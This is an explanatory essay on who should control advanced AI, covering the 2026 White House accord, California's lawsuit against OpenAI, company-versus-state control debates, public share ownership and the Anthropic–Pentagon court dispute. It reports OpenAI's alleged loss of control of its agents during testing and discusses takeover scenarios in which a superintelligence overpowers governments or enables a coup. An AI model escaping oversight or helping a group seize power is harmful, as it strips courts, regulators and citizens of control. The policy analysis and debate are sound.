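On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and several other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages each company to use an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and President Donald Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", so they had little reason to expect the White House to punish a breach. OpenAI later said that its agreements with the four evaluators supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may have put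 pressure on OpenAI to act, but the company still decided how much to do.

A company's voluntary promise can sometimes acquire legal force. On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the company and the foundation that is supposed to control it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The case rests on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

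Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. The court has not yet decided whether his allegations are true.

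If Bonta wins, developers will have more reason to keep their promises. But a company that openly withdraws a promise deceives nobody, so a lawsuit for misleading the public would probably not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. To protect developers from such claims, lawyers may advise them to promise less.

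## If the state controls AI developers, who limits the state?

Bonta could sue OpenAI because the company has a government above it. That protection would fail if a developer became too powerful for regulators and courts to restrain. But a state that took control of the most capable AI would have no government above it. People disagree about which is the greater danger, and some see little difference between them.

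### A company too strong for its government

*Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that private companies should not have the power of nation states and that one might soon get it. As AI improves, people will increasingly need AI to defend against AI. Software companies will need it to find security flaws before attackers do, and armies will need it to fight other armies' machines. For now the leading developers are only a few months apart, so nobody has to depend on just one.

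A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI took over AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. If each company's systems double their research output every year, the leader's systems do about 19 per cent more research than the rival's. If they double it every month, the leader's do eight times as much. The police and the army might then have to rely on the leader's AI, even for protection against the leader. If that AI obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the law, the government would depend on AI it didn't control.

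The post proposes two legal requirements. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep its best system to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly changing whom the models obey. A third party would verify both. These rules would restrain companies more than they would restrain governments, because a model that obeys the law offers little protection against a ruler who can rewrite the law, as Bukele did.

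*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* gives another reason for state control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. If governments controlled it, fewer organisations could build it carelessly or misuse it. The essay suggests that officials might not need to nationalise a developer. They could visit its offices, ask it to keep them informed and mention that refusing might have legal consequences, for instance under the laws on exporting military technology. Such control would be quick, but courts and legislatures might never learn enough about it to object. The essay also warns that state control could put AGI in dangerous hands and make a race with China more hostile, and it does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

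### Officials who want the technology for themselves

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that people who fear AI should not ask governments to control it. Most of the harm from a global disaster would fall outside any one country's borders and after its leaders had left office, so they have little reason to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to build better weapons and to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders. He therefore expects governments to slow useful AI while speeding up its military and police uses. He thinks they did this with nuclear technology, restricting civilian power while racing each other to build bombs.

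He also warns that campaigners cannot control what happens to a law after it passes. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, and he says these now delay solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects.

*Misalignment by design*, from the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that governments have lacked the capacity to monitor and manage millions of people, and that AI will give it to them. The institute would rely on existing laws against wrongs such as fraud and negligence. Those laws mostly apply after the harm is done, so they are poorly suited to a disaster that might make lawsuits impossible.

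Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong but think having none would be worse, just as a risky operation may be the best choice for a patient who will otherwise die. He wanted targeted rules that would be hard to corrupt, beginning with a requirement that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do. His most ambitious proposal was to confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, where many countries would vote on each major training run.

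A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would trust companies instead, when they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies look further ahead than politicians. A farmer who is about to retire will not exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of his farm. This reasoning applies to the soil but not to the neighbours' river, because a buyer does not pay the farmer extra for keeping the river clean. Tabarrok accepts that AI companies can do great harm to other people, but he doubts that governments can be relied on to improve the companies' incentives.

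Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, explained why people who fear AI might still disagree about regulating it. He worries that strict controls could lead to totalitarianism, or that governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Suppose strict controls would halve the risk of an AI disaster but add a 10 per cent risk of a permanent dictatorship, which would be equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 80 per cent should support the controls, because they reduce the total risk to about 50 per cent. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent should oppose them, because they raise the total to about 15 per cent.

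Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, thinks AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely. He supports a pause partly to allow more time to prevent it. If he is right, leaving AI unregulated also carries a risk of dictatorship, but the sum above includes that risk only for regulation.

### Whoever holds the strongest system

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Michael Dickens thinks it makes little difference whether a company or a state is first to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Suppose DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds one, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The AI could defeat soldiers the president sent to its data centres, and the project head could refuse an order from Congress to hand over the system. Even if the AI did exactly as it was told, democracy would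 survive only with the permission of whoever controlled the AI.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a race with China. Supporters of a US race usually assume that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other country's army. If so, the few Americans who controlled it could also defeat the rest of the United States, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to move fast and in secret. Katzke and Futerman show that anyone who uses this assumption to justify a race should also worry about a coup at home, though they do not try to prove the assumption itself.

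Some readers of Dickens's essay thought he was too pessimistic. One pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, did not take over the country. But Oppenheimer had no aircrews to drop the bombs and no police to govern for him, while a superintelligence might do both jobs for its developers. Other readers expected many superintelligent systems that could police one another. This objection is stronger because Dickens's conclusion depends on one group being far ahead of everyone else.

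Dickens sees two possible solutions. AI might improve slowly and spread widely, so that no new system could overpower all the older ones combined, though wide access would also make misuse easier. Or the AI might refuse any order that violated people's rights. Its owners would have to be unable to change this behavior, which would bring it closer than any constitution to a limit that nobody can remove. But that means they also could not correct mistakes in its design.

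### Dividing control

People who distrust both companies and governments may prefer to divide control among regulators, courts, auditors, legislatures and several developers. Bullock and colleagues recommend something similar: technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with human oversight, and regulation that can adapt.

This is Madison's plan applied to AI, and de Jasay's objection to Madison applies too, because a judge who cannot stop a tank could not stop a superintelligence either. If one system could overpower everything else, dividing authority over it among several offices would achieve little, so at least two independent organisations would need systems of similar strength. But Planned Obsolescence points out that keeping companies level in their race also leaves them less time for safety. Divided control therefore seems most promising while no system has that much power,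 and it works only if the people who share control have reason to use it.

### A treasury that owns shares

A government that taxes AI companies gains when they grow, and it would gain more if it owned them. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law requiring the largest AI companies to give half their shares to a public fund, which he expected to be worth $7 trillion. Avi-Yonah explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, partly in direct payments to the public. Seven commissioners would run it. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

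The proposal draws on the work of law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who argue that AI companies took the public's data from the internet without paying for it, and that shares would repay the public and give it a voice in company decisions. The shares would also provide money if AI destroyed jobs and revenue from wage taxes fell. A company could no longer avoid paying the Treasury by reporting large profits to shareholders but none to the government. Public funds in Norway and Alaska already own shares in private companies. A stake created by Congress would be more accountable than one negotiated by a president.

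These are good arguments for sharing the gains from AI, but they do not settle who would supervise the companies. When the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, two former officials, Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, asked whether policymakers would act as "national stewards or as corporate shareholders". That conflict already exists to some extent, because the government takes 21 cents of every dollar of profit in corporate tax. If it also owned half of a company, it would have a claim to half of the remaining 79 cents, or about 60 cents in all.

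Suppose a regulator is considering a delay that would reduce the value of AI companies by 2 per cent. A $7 trillion fund would lose $140 billion, or 40 per cent of its annual payout. Citizens who expected a payment might object to the delay as strongly as the companies. The proposed commissioners would face the same conflict, because they would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency.

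Owning shares would also give a government some reason for caution, since a disaster could make the shares worthless. Avi-Yonah adds that voters might blame a government for harm done to them by a company it partly owned. But the payments would arrive every year, while the disaster might never happen or might happen under another government.

Avi-Yonah doubts that the plan would produce steady income. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent after 14 years. He cares more about control and would give the government a "golden share", which carries special powers however small the holding. He also points to early twentieth-century American utilities, such as power companies, whose prices and services governments regulated closely.

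Under the utility model, a government can control a company without profiting from its growth, an advantage he does not stress. A fund could also avoid much of the conflict by not owning companies that its government regulates. Norway's oil fund, for example, invests only abroad.

### The regulator that promoted nuclear power

The United States has tried making one body both promote and supervise a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 it also told the commission to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers.

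A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s, researchers updated the study for larger reactors and found that the number could reach 45,000. The commission did not release the update until 1973. By then some of its own researchers had testified at public hearings that they doubted whether the reactors' emergency cooling systems would work.

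Outsiders did restrain the commission, though slowly. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission was failing to consider the environmental effects of the plants it licensed. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing, and a separate agency took over research and weapons.

The split left some problems unsolved. Many of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission, and a presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that its promotional attitude still influenced them. The new regulator also had no general authority over the factories that made nuclear weapons, which the government itself continued to supervise. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes.

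This history partly supports Tabarrok, because the government was most lenient with its own weapons programme. But courts and Congress were able to force a change that gave civilian nuclear power a more independent regulator. That independence has limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A separate AI regulator would also depend on later governments leaving it alone, and it would miss some of the greatest dangers if it could not inspect the state's own systems.

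### The powers that regulators have now

No government has put one body in charge of all AI. In Europe and the American states, the officials who hold the main powers over developers answer to courts and cannot rewrite the laws they enforce.

| Law | Who can use it | Who can review its use | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | EU courts | European Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal |
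| California's frontier AI law | State attorney general | Courts | Legislature and governor |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Courts | Legislature and governor |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can adjust some technical thresholds itself, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the strictest rules, but Parliament or the Council can block the change. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the European Commission also promotes the industry it regulates, by helping to pay for large AI computing centres in Europe.

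California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's audit law adds outside scrutiny, but auditors, like METR, can only report what they find. All three state legislatures can change their laws.

For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the largest European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that company's revenue.

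These laws restrain companies much more than governments. The EU bans some uses of AI by the state, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but not for those arising from lawful activity by the federal government. A company could therefore comply fully while helping a government do what Tabarrok and Dickens fear.

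The American states also have a government above them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws. Even so, having more than one regulator can help when one is friendly to the industry. California sued OpenAI seven weeks after Trump praised the leading developers for policing themselves.

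### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US government used its AI, Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could attack people without human control. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see directly how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

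In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

In February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

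Hegseth had told Anthropic that no supplier would ever have a veto over his department. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. That is a good argument for his position, and anyone worried about a developer becoming stronger than the state should take it seriously. But the department could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The courts had to decide whether the department could also punish Anthropic for saying no.

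Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its authority under the first law. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under the second law, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

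The laws define a supply chain risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the second law did not require hostile intent. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and these judges thought it reasonable to fear that it might refuse during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

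The majority also excused the department for skipping steps the law required before excluding a supplier, because it found that skipping them had made no difference. Only Congress can change the law that limits Hegseth's power. But if judges accept his view of what counts as a risk and forgive missed procedures, he has some control over how far those limits reach. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a transport company could now become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

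Still, the courts partly restrained the government. The California ruling removed the most damaging punishment, a ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The appeals court let the department keep the company's products out of its own contracts, which is a much narrower power.

The dispute also resembles Weingast's game, in which a ruler can rob one group if the other stands aside. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, so a rival could win military work by accepting the terms Anthropic had refused. Yet the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade groups, retired military officers and 149 former judges. Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a contract,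 so the briefs show sympathy for Anthropic more than willingness to share its punishment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). But even a complete victory would not restore the two limits Anthropic wanted. The department could still buy AI from a company that allowed every lawful use, and only a change in the law would stop the department from using that AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons wherever existing law permits them.
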